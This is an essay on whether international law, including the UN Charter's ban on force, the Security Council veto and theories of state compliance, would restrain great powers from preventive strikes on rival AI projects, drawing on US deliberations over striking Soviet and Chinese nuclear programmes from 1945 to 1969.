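# Whether International Law Restrains Great Powers Considering Preventive Strikes on AI

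## The rules on using force and who can enforce them

A preventive strike on AI would be an attack or act of sabotage by one state to disable another's AI project before it produces a system the first state fears. In the usual scenario, the United States or China believes its rival is close to a decisive system, perhaps a superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and considers destroying the data centres while there is still time. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the race for advanced AI could tempt states into war, either to secure the technology's advantages or to deny them to a rival. Other strategists expect threats of sabotage to deter any bid for dominance, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says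 It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that an Obama-era national security adviser had called on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. International law forbids most such attacks, but it also lets the most likely attackers veto any enforcement against themselves.

### The ban and its exceptions

The *jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may use force, as distinct from the law on how it must fight. Its core is a few sentences of the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

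Some governments and scholars argue that this wording does not prohibit a raid that takes no land and topples no government, because such a raid is not "against" anyone's territory or independence. A quick strike on a data centre would fit that reading. A committee of lawyers from some two dozen countries rejected this reading in the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), partly because the Charter's drafters made clear in 1945 that they wanted no loopholes.

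"Force" in Article 2(4) means armed or physical force, so bombing a building where a rival trains AI clearly counts. The drafters rejected proposals to include economic pressure, so a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival lies outside the article. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force, though it might break a separate rule against coercive intervention in another state's internal affairs. The article also bans threats of force. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use.

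The Charter contains two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its action to the Council in an "Article 51 letter". In the committee's view, failing to send one does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, but it can count as evidence that the action was not self-defence.

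An "armed attack" is narrower than "force". In 1986 the ICJ distinguished the two by the scale and effects of the act. The committee thinks the bar is fairly low in practice, and that most force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage would meet it. Training an AI model, however capable, is not an armed attack, but a missile strike on a data centre would in all likelihood be one, and would give the state that owns the site, and any ally it asks for help, a right to fight back.

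Even a state with a right of self-defence must respect two limits, necessity and proportionality. Both come from customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Necessity means that force is the only effective defence available. A government need not open talks while missiles are landing, but if talks or sanctions would remove the danger, force is unlawful. Proportionality means weighing the harm the defending state does against the legitimate aim of halting the attack and preventing its continuation, so the response does not have to match the attack in size.

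### The Caroline correspondence

The hardest question under Article 51 is whether a state must wait until it has been attacked before using force. The standard answer comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States a century before the Charter. In 1837 American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to carry men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December a force from Canada crossed into the United States, drove off the crew and set the ship on fire. Britain said it had acted in self-defence.

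Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, addressed the plea in letters to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, in 1842. Webster granted that self-defence could excuse such a raid, but only where the need was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The raiders must also have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lawyers derive the test of imminence, which requires that the attack be about to happen, from the first phrase. They trace the limits of necessity and proportionality to the same letters.

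Webster was writing when war was still a lawful way to settle disputes, and lawyers have argued since 1945 over how much of the old right survives. One camp reads the UN Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" literally and allows no force before an attack. The other holds that the older right to meet an imminent attack continues, and the Charter's French text is less strict about timing. In the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), a panel of senior figures appointed by the Secretary-General sided with the second camp, saying that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Pakistan, Mexico and Turkey were among the states that objected to any change that would let states use force earlier. The International Law Association's committee saw growing support for a narrow right to act against manifestly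 imminent attacks, but no clear majority on either side. It would ask a state to identify a specific attack and "objectively verifiable indicators" that it is coming.

### Pre-emptive and preventive force

Pre-emptive force, also called anticipatory force, is used to stop an attack that the defending state believes is about to happen. Suppose State A intercepts orders for State B's AI system to shut down State A's air defences within hours, at the start of a missile attack, and State A bombs the data centre that runs the system. Many states would accept that as self-defence if the evidence is good and nothing else would stop the attack.

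Preventive force targets a threat that may arise later, with no attack under way or about to begin. In this case, the same government learns that its rival will finish training a far more powerful model next year. Although nobody has ordered an attack, the government bombs the data centre because it fears what the rival could do once the model exists. Writers use the two words inconsistently, and some call both cases "pre-emptive", so the facts of a strike are a better guide to which kind it is than the label its defenders give it.

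Most states and most international lawyers regard preventive force as unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it. The clearest precedent is from 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (Just Security, 2026) recalls that the United States explained its vote in favour by saying that there was no evidence that Iraq was preparing an attack, and that the capacity to injure or even destroy another state is not in itself a sufficient ground for defensive force. It is difficult to see how an unfinished AI model could justify a strike if a nuclear reactor did not.

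An AI project is, if anything, further from an attack. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank behind the report that Wilkins covered, points out that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at or above human level) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and could fail. A government pleading self-defence would have to show that the project will succeed, that it will yield a usable weapon, and that the rival has decided to use it soon. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

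The best argument for the minority view is about timing. Webster's test assumes a visible stage between the making of a weapon and its use, such as troops massing at a border. With a superintelligent system, there might be no such stage. By the time an attack was imminent, the defending state could have lost any means of stopping it, so its last real chance to defend itself would come while the system was still in training. On this reasoning, legality should depend on whether the defending state is about to lose its chance to act, and not only on whether an attack is about to start.

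After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush argued for action against more distant threats from terrorists and "rogue states". The International Law Association's committee found very limited support for the idea among other states and noted that the United States later reaffirmed the need for imminence. Just Security denies that the United States ever adopted the preventive theory. Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend some force against non-imminent threats, provided that the threatened force is grave, but call their own position "highly provocative". They consider how the defending state could use AI in its calculations. They expect AI to change what counts as necessary and as a last resort, so that some strikes now classed as too early would qualify as anticipatory. They also expect it to help the state plan for the aftermath of a strike, which in their view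 would make the illegality less serious.

The timing argument is persuasive when a surprise attack would be decisive and there is strong evidence of hostile intent. But if it were a general rule, two states racing to build AI, such as the United States and China, could each claim that its last chance to act was closing, and both would be legally entitled to bomb the other at the same time. Outsiders would also find it nearly impossible to check these claims, because they would depend on forecasts of what a model will be able to do.

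According to the American Society of International Law's commentary *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*, the UN panel advised states with a good case for acting against a distant threat to take their arguments and evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive action. That advice fails when the threat comes from a great power, because the Council's permanent members can veto the authorisation.

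### How the Council enforces the ban, and how a veto stops it

If one great power bombed another's data centre, any UN member could bring the matter to the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the other ten serve two-year terms.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Security Council's enforcement powers. The Council first decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then call for provisional measures such as a ceasefire (Article 40), impose sanctions on trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations (Article 41), or, if sanctions would be inadequate, turn to military force (Article 42). Member states must carry out its decisions. The founders meant the Council to have troops on call, but that force was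 never created, so the Council instead authorises willing states to use "all necessary means".

Article 27(3) requires nine votes for each of these decisions, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, but its vote against does, which is known as the veto. If a permanent member carried out the bombing and votes against a Chapter VII resolution condemning it, the resolution fails even if the other fourteen members vote in favor.

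Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting in the Security Council, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and under a similar provision on regional bodies. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military force, so a permanent member can vote on enforcement against itself. It can also block its own suspension or expulsion from the UN, since both require a recommendation from the Council.

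The veto protects the target as well. If the United States asked the Council to authorise a strike on a Chinese AI project, China would veto it, and the United States would veto a Chinese request to strike an American project. The right of self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. If a veto blocks those measures, the state under attack may go on defending itself, within the limits of necessity and proportionality, and the Council will issue no binding order to stop the fighting.

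### What remains after a veto

The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, can take up the matter. Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but under the Assembly's 1950 resolution Uniting for Peace, it can meet in emergency session within 24 hours when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting. It can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council can call the session, and no veto applies because the vote is procedural. The Council used this procedure in 2022 to convene the Assembly days after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly's recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority and are not binding.

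Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, count this among the signs of a more assertive Assembly. The debate pressures the vetoing state to explain itself publicly, but it carries no penalty and leaves the veto in place.

The ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its authority, whether by an agreement to submit that dispute, a clause in an earlier treaty or a standing declaration under Article 36 of its Statute (printed with the Charter in United Nations, 2015). Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force, with reservations. A state that loses must comply. If it refuses, the winner can turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the Charter, but the United States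 used its veto there in 1986 after losing to Nicaragua.

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, has had jurisdiction over the crime of aggression since July 2018. It cannot try nationals of non-member states for that crime unless the Security Council refers the situation. China, Russia and the United States are not members, and each could veto a referral.

Individual states can act without any of these bodies. Kinga Tibori-Szabó, a practitioner of international criminal law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Ban on Force or the System* (2025) that they can break off diplomatic relations, expel nationals, stop trade and investment, or cut aid, alone or through regional organisations. Tibori-Szabó concedes that such measures may be slow, politically biased or ineffective. Measures against the United States or China would also harm the states imposing them, many of which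 depend on the offender for trade, and some for protection.

Hathaway and Patrick accept part of the case that the ban on force means nothing to a great power. They find that major powers have wide latitude, and that other states have often been lenient towards "surgical strikes" on weapons programmes, the closest existing parallel to a strike on AI. They also observe that the most powerful countries have not fought a hot war with each other since 1945, though they give nuclear deterrence and economic interdependence some of the credit. States that break the ban have usually defended their actions in its terms, most often as self-defence. Tibori-Szabó attributes that habit to the consequences of being seen to break the ban, but these are mildest for the states that can veto any Security Council response. If no one can punish a great power centrally, the law can affect its decision only through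 other channels.

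## Theories of why states obey these rules, or do not

When a great power leaves a rival's data centre alone, its behaviour matches Article 2(4), even if no one in the government considered the article. Lawyers call this match compliance, whatever its cause. The government may have feared retaliation, doubted that bombs would set the rival back for long, or expected the rival's project to fail on its own. Theories of compliance disagree about whether law adds anything to these reasons and, if so, how.

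### Interest and power

Realists hold that states base their actions on power and security, and that legal rules mostly reflect the result. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, defends a version called offensive realism. He argues that great powers seek as much power as they can safely get because no world government protects states from one another, and that international institutions have little effect of their own. Just Security's *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order* (2026) argues against this theory, which it describes as holding that states respect treaties only while the treaties serve their interests, and that a change in the balance of power makes the agreements obsolete. The theory predicts that a great power able to destroy a rival's lead in AI with acceptable consequences for itself would do so, and that law would affect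 only how it justified the strike.

In *A Theory of Customary International Law*, the American law professors Goldsmith and Posner (1999) made the realist view more precise, and they extended their account in a 2005 book. They assume that states are rational and selfish, leave out any wish to obey the law for its own sake, and use four models to explain what lawyers call customary law.

The simplest explanation is coincidence of interest. If a state would lose more than it gained by bombing a neighbour, it refrains, and would do so even if no rule existed. In coordination, states want a common practice and care little which one, as when two navies need a shared radio frequency for emergencies. Once they have picked a frequency, neither gains by switching alone. In coercion, a strong state forces a weaker one to comply. If refusing inspectors would bring sanctions that hurt the weaker state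 more than admitting them would, it admits them.

The remaining model, cooperation, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither does. Suppose two AI powers each get 3 a year while neither sabotages the other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. In a single year, sabotage yields more whatever the rival does, since it brings 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. But if the victim responds with sabotage every year from then on, the first saboteur gets 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Restraint is then the better choice for any state that values each year's gains more than half as much as the previous year's.

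That result depends on the game continuing. A government that expected a superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good would be close to playing a single round, in which nothing in the model would restrain it.

Goldsmith and Posner deny that customary law separately influences what states do, because calling a practice "law" does not change a payoff in any of the four models. They tested the models on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and maritime jurisdiction. They attributed most of the supposed rules to pure coincidence of interest, and the rest to bargains between pairs of states or to coercion. Their theory predicts that behaviour will change when the payoffs change, even if the rule stays the same.

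The legal scholar David Golove objected that they inferred motives from events and made little use of the many records showing what officials actually thought, as Guzman (2006) reports in *The Promise of International Law*. Inferring motives this way will nearly always lead to self-interest, because some interest can be found behind almost any decision. Golove reexamined one of their cases, the disputes between Britain and the United States over neutral shipping during the American Civil War, and his reading gave customary law a "surprisingly robust role".

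### Reputation, management and habit

Guzman accepts that states are rational and selfish but argues that they still have reason to obey international law. A state that keeps its legal obligations earns a reputation for reliability, which makes other states more willing to sign agreements with it and to honour existing ones. Breaking a rule damages that reputation. Suppose a strike would bring benefits worth 10 and provoke retaliation that does harm worth 9.5. If breaking the law would also cause a loss of trust worth 1, the state refrains because the strike is illegal. If the benefits were worth 50, the state would strike despite the same loss of trust.

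Guzman points out that customary law could have no effect at all only if no government ever faced a decision close enough for the law to tip it. He concedes that the effect of any one rule is probably small and that nobody has strong evidence of its size. Norman and Trachtman (2005), in *The Customary International Law Game*, likewise found it plausible that many states could together sustain a customary rule, depending among other things on how many are involved and how much cooperation is worth compared with cheating.

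Guzman's other mechanism is reciprocity. Canada and the United States could each divert water that flows across their border, but each gains more from their 1909 treaty than it would from breaking it and having the other side do the same. By the same reasoning, a great power that bombed foreign data centres would expose its own to attack. The law's contribution here is unclear, because the victim would probably retaliate even without it. The law could still matter by defining which acts count as a breach, or by giving third countries a reason to take the victim's side. Reputation is a similarly uncertain restraint, because a great power may also want to be known for carrying out its threats, which can favour a strike.

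Other compliance theorists put less weight on calculation. In 1968 Louis Henkin, an international lawyer at Columbia University, made the field's best-known claim, that almost all states keep almost all of their legal obligations almost all the time. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes built a "managerial" model on similar observations. They argue that breaches are seldom deliberate and result instead from ambiguous treaty texts, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. Punishment is burdensome and does not address these causes, so they recommend consultation, technical help, better dispute-settlement procedures, and openness about what each side is doing.

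If the Chayeses are right, talks should end most breaches without sanctions. Their model suits a dispute over whether a test run of an AI system had to be reported. It is much less useful when one state bombs another, because governments do that deliberately.

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the US State Department's top lawyer, argued that states obey international law because it becomes part of how their own governments work. In his account, states and private groups deal with one another across borders, argue about what a rule means, and eventually write the agreed meaning into domestic law and official routine. Officials then follow the rule because their own procedures require it. Military lawyers would review a plan to bomb a data centre, for example, and might cut targets or send it back before the head of government saw it. This theory is relatively easy to check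 because lawyers record their objections in memos. It also implies that law will restrain a government less when its leader excludes the lawyers or appoints ones who will approve anything.

### Whether Article 2(4) was dead by 1970

In 1970 Thomas Franck, an international lawyer at New York University, declared that states had killed Article 2(4). Governments from Britain and France to North Korea had used unlawful force increasingly often. Franck thought the Charter's drafters had prepared for another war like the Second World War, with armies crossing borders. Rivals now fought through infiltration and proxies, and nuclear missiles made waiting for the first blow seem suicidal. The superpowers also policed their own blocs as they liked. Franck concluded that when treaty obligations clashed with national interests, especially a superpower's, states had usually followed their interests.

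Henkin replied in 1971 that Franck had declared Article 2(4) dead too soon. The rule was badly weakened, he argued, but it had become a norm of behaviour and had deterred violations. He thought Franck had judged it only by its failures. A list of breaches leaves out the wars that governments considered and then decided against.

Franck and Henkin largely agreed about the record of violations but disagreed about what would have happened without the rule. Franck's list of violations could not settle this, because a long list of attacks is consistent with a law that prevents most attacks and with one that prevents none. Henkin could not settle it by pointing to peaceful borders either, since most states do not want to invade their neighbours.

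### What a high rate of compliance can hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised a general objection to the managerial school. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States likewise tend to avoid signing treaties they expect to break, so high compliance may show only that the rules require little. The better measure is a treaty's "depth", the distance between what it requires and what states would have done without it.

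States can have a high rate of compliance with a law even if the law has little or no effect on them. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which one state could bomb another's facilities. In 90 of them, an attack would do the attacker more harm than good, so the state holds back with or without a rule. In the other 10, the attacker would gain more than it lost. If the law has no effect, all 10 attacks take place and compliance is 90 per cent. If the law prevents half of them, compliance is 95 per cent. Halving the number of attacks therefore raises the compliance rate by only 5 percentage points. To find out whether the law had an effect, a researcher has to identify the 10 disputes in which the government was seriously tempted to attack and examine why it did or did not.

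Defenders of international law often point out that states complied with 82 per cent of the International Court of Justice's rulings between 1986 and 2014 (Raag Yadava, *What Can We Expect of International Law?*, The India Forum, 2025). The same objection applies to this figure, because the states most likely to defy the court can usually avoid its jurisdiction by withholding their consent.

Downs and colleagues also modelled how much punishment a deeper agreement needs. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so retaliation must last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but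 the need for more punishment as agreements deepen is general.

Their argument concerned treaties that regulate things like tariffs and arms levels, so applying it to the ban on force takes some care. In 1945 the great powers accepted a far-reaching ban, together with a Security Council veto that protected them from its enforcement. The ban is shallow for a state that has no wish to attack anyone, but very deep for one that thinks its rival is months from a decisive AI system, because obeying it could mean giving up the last chance to act. If their argument holds, the ban should fail in that case unless a breach would bring serious consequences from somewhere other than the Security Council.

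### Legitimacy

Twenty years after pronouncing Article 2(4) dead, Franck tried to explain why states obey rules that nobody enforces. *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) argues that some rules exert a "compliance pull" because states believe that the rules were made properly and operate properly. Franck listed four properties that strengthen this pull. Determinacy is clarity about what the rule forbids. Symbolic validation is the ceremony and pedigree that mark a rule as authoritative. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike. Adherence means that the rule rests on accepted higher rules about how law is made.

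The ban on preventive force does well on pedigree and adherence because it comes from the Charter. It does less well on determinacy, because states disagree about imminence, and worse on coherence, because the permanent members can excuse themselves. In *What Remains of Law Against War* (2024), O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, attributes much of the ban's decline to this lack of coherence. She argues that since the Cold War the United States and its allies have promoted a two-tier order in which members may use force on thin legal grounds, and that this has weakened the ban's pull toward compliance for every state. As a remedy, she suggests that influential states set an example by obeying the law.

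In *After Anarchy* (2007), the political scientist Ian Hurd argued that states value the Security Council's approval because other states see its authority as legitimate, which gives even a strong government a reason to seek a resolution before it acts. That belief can also fade, as it did in the 1990s when Libya campaigned against UN sanctions imposed over the Lockerbie bombing, presenting them as unfair. In 1998 African governments announced that they would stop observing part of the sanctions. The United States and Britain then accepted a trial in the Netherlands, a compromise they had long resisted.

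The claim that states obey rules because they consider them legitimate is harder to test than the claim that they obey out of self-interest. If the only evidence that a state considered a rule legitimate is that it obeyed, the explanation is circular. A fair test needs separate evidence of the state's belief, or a case in which a state obeyed to its own significant disadvantage when nobody could punish it.

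### Law as a licence for force

Hurd (2016), in *The permissive power of the ban on war*, argues that international law makes some wars easier as well as restraining states. Before 1945, a European ruler might justify war by pointing to an unpaid debt or a disputed succession. The UN Charter ruled out such grounds but kept self-defence, so a government that fights for its security can now call its war lawful, which is a stronger justification than calling it useful. Powerful states have since extended self-defence to more distant and less imminent threats, and their practice has become evidence of what the law allows. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article on the American "forever war", argues that this extension turns the law of self-defence into a legal foundation for open-ended military action.

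Hurd calls the ban on the use of force a law "that cannot be broken", since a state's own security interests decide whether its war counts as self-defence. That is too strong, because other governments also judge the plea, and they rejected Israel's after the raid on Osirak. A more modest version of the argument is persuasive: a plea of self-defence can help a government win over hesitant ministers, allies who control airbases, and officers who want to know that their orders are lawful. If law works this way, new self-defence arguments should sometimes come before a decision to use force and make it easier, instead of justifying it afterwards.

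Ryan Goodman, then at Harvard Law School, had already answered a related worry in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006). Critics feared that if law let states intervene to stop a genocide without the Security Council's approval, aggressors would use that right as a pretext. Goodman replied that a pretext can constrain the leader who uses it. A government that has told its public it is fighting to save civilians has built support around that aim, so it will find it harder to switch to conquest and easier to stop when the civilians are safe.

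The reply applies only partly to self-defence. A state that says it bombed a data centre to stop an attack planned for that night will struggle to explain a second week of bombing. If it says it acted against the rival's growing capability, it can use the same reason to justify further strikes indefinitely, because the rival can always rebuild. Goodman's mechanism also operates mainly after a government has chosen its justification, so a public justification may keep a war small without preventing the first strike.

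Yadava, writing in The India Forum, takes a position between the sceptics and the idealists. Governments have to describe their actions in legal language, and Yadava argues that an implausible description exposes them to criticism, lost trade and strained alliances. A state may still ignore these consequences where it sees a vital interest. Hathaway and Patrick warn that repeated bad arguments also weaken the law's legitimacy. An unconvincing legal justification may therefore embarrass the government that makes it and also give the next government one to cite.

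### Whether the ban ever bound great powers

Recent attacks by permanent members have revived the argument between Franck and Henkin. Muharemović (2026), in *Was the Prohibition of the Use of Force Ever Operationally Binding on Great Powers?*, argues that the ban on force has always been a weak constraint on them, imposing only diplomatic friction, strain on coalitions and the need for an excuse. Muharemović defines a strong constraint as a rule whose enforcement reliably deters even the most powerful, as laws against murder do in a well-run state. After reviewing cases from the Soviet invasion of Hungary to the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, Muharemović concludes that the ban never stopped a permanent member whose vital interests were at stake.

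The article's statistics give its case less support. They show 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. But that count includes governments fighting rebels at home, which Article 2(4) does not regulate, and, as Muharemović acknowledges, none of the datasets separates lawful from unlawful force. Muharemović also acknowledges that the case studies cover only attacks that took place, so they would miss any case in which a permanent member held back partly for legal reasons. The claim about "vital interests" would also be impossible to disprove if an interest counted as vital because a state went to war over it.

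Muharemović sees a new danger in the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026, which US officials described as law enforcement. A government that stretches self-defence at least accepts that it needs an exception to the ban on the use of force, whereas calling the operation law enforcement implied that the ban did not apply. Even so, the administration's choice of a legal label suggests that it still saw some value in having one.

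In defense of the law, Hathaway and Patrick observe that no UN member has disappeared through conquest and that states seldom extract treaties by threatening invasion, though conquest and coerced treaties were once common. Just Security cites research finding that the ban served as a guideline for states from 1945 to 2020, and argues that it weakens when allies stay silent about each other's breaches. According to Lawfare's *Laws of War*, the realist Stephen Walt attributes the change more to nationalism and the cost of occupying foreign land than to the law.

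If Walt's explanation is even partly right, the decline of conquest is weak evidence that great powers would spare each other's AI projects. The need to occupy territory and the long nationalist revolts that foreign troops provoke may have helped end conquest, but they would do little to prevent a strike on a data centre, which requires no occupation.

### Evidence that would favour each theory

Several of these theories could be true at once, of different governments or different stages of one decision. The following findings would count in favour of each:

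- Realism: a government changed its mind when the expected costs or gains changed, and its private records show little interest in the law.
- Guzman's reputation theory: the costs and benefits of force were close, and officials held back because they expected to lose agreements or trust that they valued.
- The managerial model: a breach arose from an unclear rule or a lack of means, and talks ended it without punishment.
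- Koh's theory: lawyers or other officials blocked or altered a plan that the leader wanted, through procedures that already existed.
- Legitimacy: a state obeyed at real cost although nobody could punish it, or obedience fell after a display of double standards while interests stayed the same.
- Hurd's licence: ministers or allies who had refused to support an attack agreed to it once lawyers supplied a self-defence argument.
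- Goodman's reply: a government stopped short of a goal within its military reach because the goal went beyond the reason it had given in public.

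## Strikes considered on Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, 1945 to 1969

Between 1945 and 1969, officials in Washington and Moscow discussed attacking a rival before its nuclear weapons became too dangerous, and each time their governments held back. Henkin thought Franck had left out decisions of this kind. They are also the nearest precedent for a strike on AI, because the target was a potentially decisive technology that the rival had not yet mastered. Advocates of MAIM draw on the same history. Many of the American files are now open, so researchers can read what officials wrote when they did not expect the public to see it.

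### The American debate on preventive war

The United States had the only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. In 1950 Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered. The air force suspended him. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such thinking was far more common inside the government than historians had assumed.

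The fullest official answer came in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret strategy review of April 1950. It compared four courses: existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength, which it recommended. Supporters of war held that the Soviet Union was already in effect at war with the West, and that the West would probably not mobilise until real war forced it to. *NSC 68* called this a powerful argument in the light of history.

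NSC 68, a US policy paper of 1950, rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union partly on military grounds. The United States could attack at once only with atomic bombs, and the paper estimated that these would not make the Kremlin surrender or stop its forces from overrunning most of Eurasia. A long war in defence of Western Europe would follow, and the region would be ruined in the fighting.

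The other grounds were moral and political. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had sought a peaceful settlement in good faith. Even a victorious United States would then struggle to build a stable international order. NSC 68 acknowledged that these considerations could not be measured, but concluded that they ruled out any attack except a counter-attack against a blow "on its way or about to be delivered".

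The passage on war does not mention law. The same chapter cites the UN Charter, but mainly as a standard for the terms the West should offer in negotiations. Still, the drafters' exception is very close to the narrow right of anticipatory self-defence that lawyers trace to Webster, and their worry about leaving settlements untried resembles the legal requirement of necessity. They may have absorbed the legal rule without naming it, or the moral idea and the legal rule may both descend from older thinking about just war.

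Four years later a reporter asked President Eisenhower about calls from people in high places for preventive war. He replied that such a war was now impossible (*The President's News Conference*, 1954). He said it would have to be a quick police action that avoided a greater catastrophe, and that a war leaving several cities in ruins would itself be the catastrophe. When another reporter asked whether his objections were only military, he said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but that the idea was too unthinkable to need them.

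Eisenhower had been less certain in private. In September 1953, weeks after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment, as a duty to future generations. By the end of 1954, however, his administration had rejected preventive war in its basic security policy.

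Scholars disagree about why the advocates of war lost. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that a norm restrained both Truman and Eisenhower, namely the shared belief that the United States does not start preventive wars. Trachtenberg gives more weight to the military balance, and his evidence of how often officials discussed preventive war makes it hard to call it a taboo. The military objections would probably have been enough without the norm. In 1950 the United States did not expect to win quickly, and by 1954 Soviet bombers could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, at least against American allies. Law does not appear as a reason against war in either the 1950 review or the news conference.

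### Planning against China, 1963 and 1964

China's programme was an easier target, because China had no bomb yet and the Americans knew of only a few important sites. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American planning from declassified files. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would be "intolerable", and by the end of 1963 the military had drawn up a plan for bombing China's nuclear plants. The administration thus went further than McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, suggested in 1988, when he dismissed the matter as talk without serious planning or real intent.

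Several of the early ideas depended on hiding who was responsible. William Foster, the US arms control chief, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) includes a June 1963 diary entry in which Foster told a White House meeting that, with Soviet co-operation, the Chinese could be handled even if it took an "accidental drop" on their facilities.

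The military was more cautious than this talk suggests. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the Secretary of Defense a study of ways to force China into a nuclear test ban. The options ran from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called open military force unrealistic. China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, the fighting could escalate, and the United States would struggle to justify an attack internationally. LeMay thought Soviet co-operation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in on the issue.

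The administration therefore approached the Soviet Union. In May 1963 Bundy proposed a private exchange on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who changed the subject to American plans for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, the subject of China was so delicate that the British agreed Harriman should raise it alone with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant bombing. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

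Taiwan's government was keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, son of President Chiang Kai-shek, proposed a commando raid on China's nuclear sites with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, but he did not reject the idea, and the two governments agreed to set up a planning group.

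The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a China specialist on the State Department's planning staff. In 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would be too exposed to American retaliation to use it first. In April 1964 he concluded in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* that a direct attack would at best set the programme back by four or five years. Some plants might be missing from the target list, and lasting damage would require killing scientists or destroying laboratories that could not be identified from photographs. China might also retaliate against Taiwan, forcing the United States to choose between a wider war and abandoning an ally.

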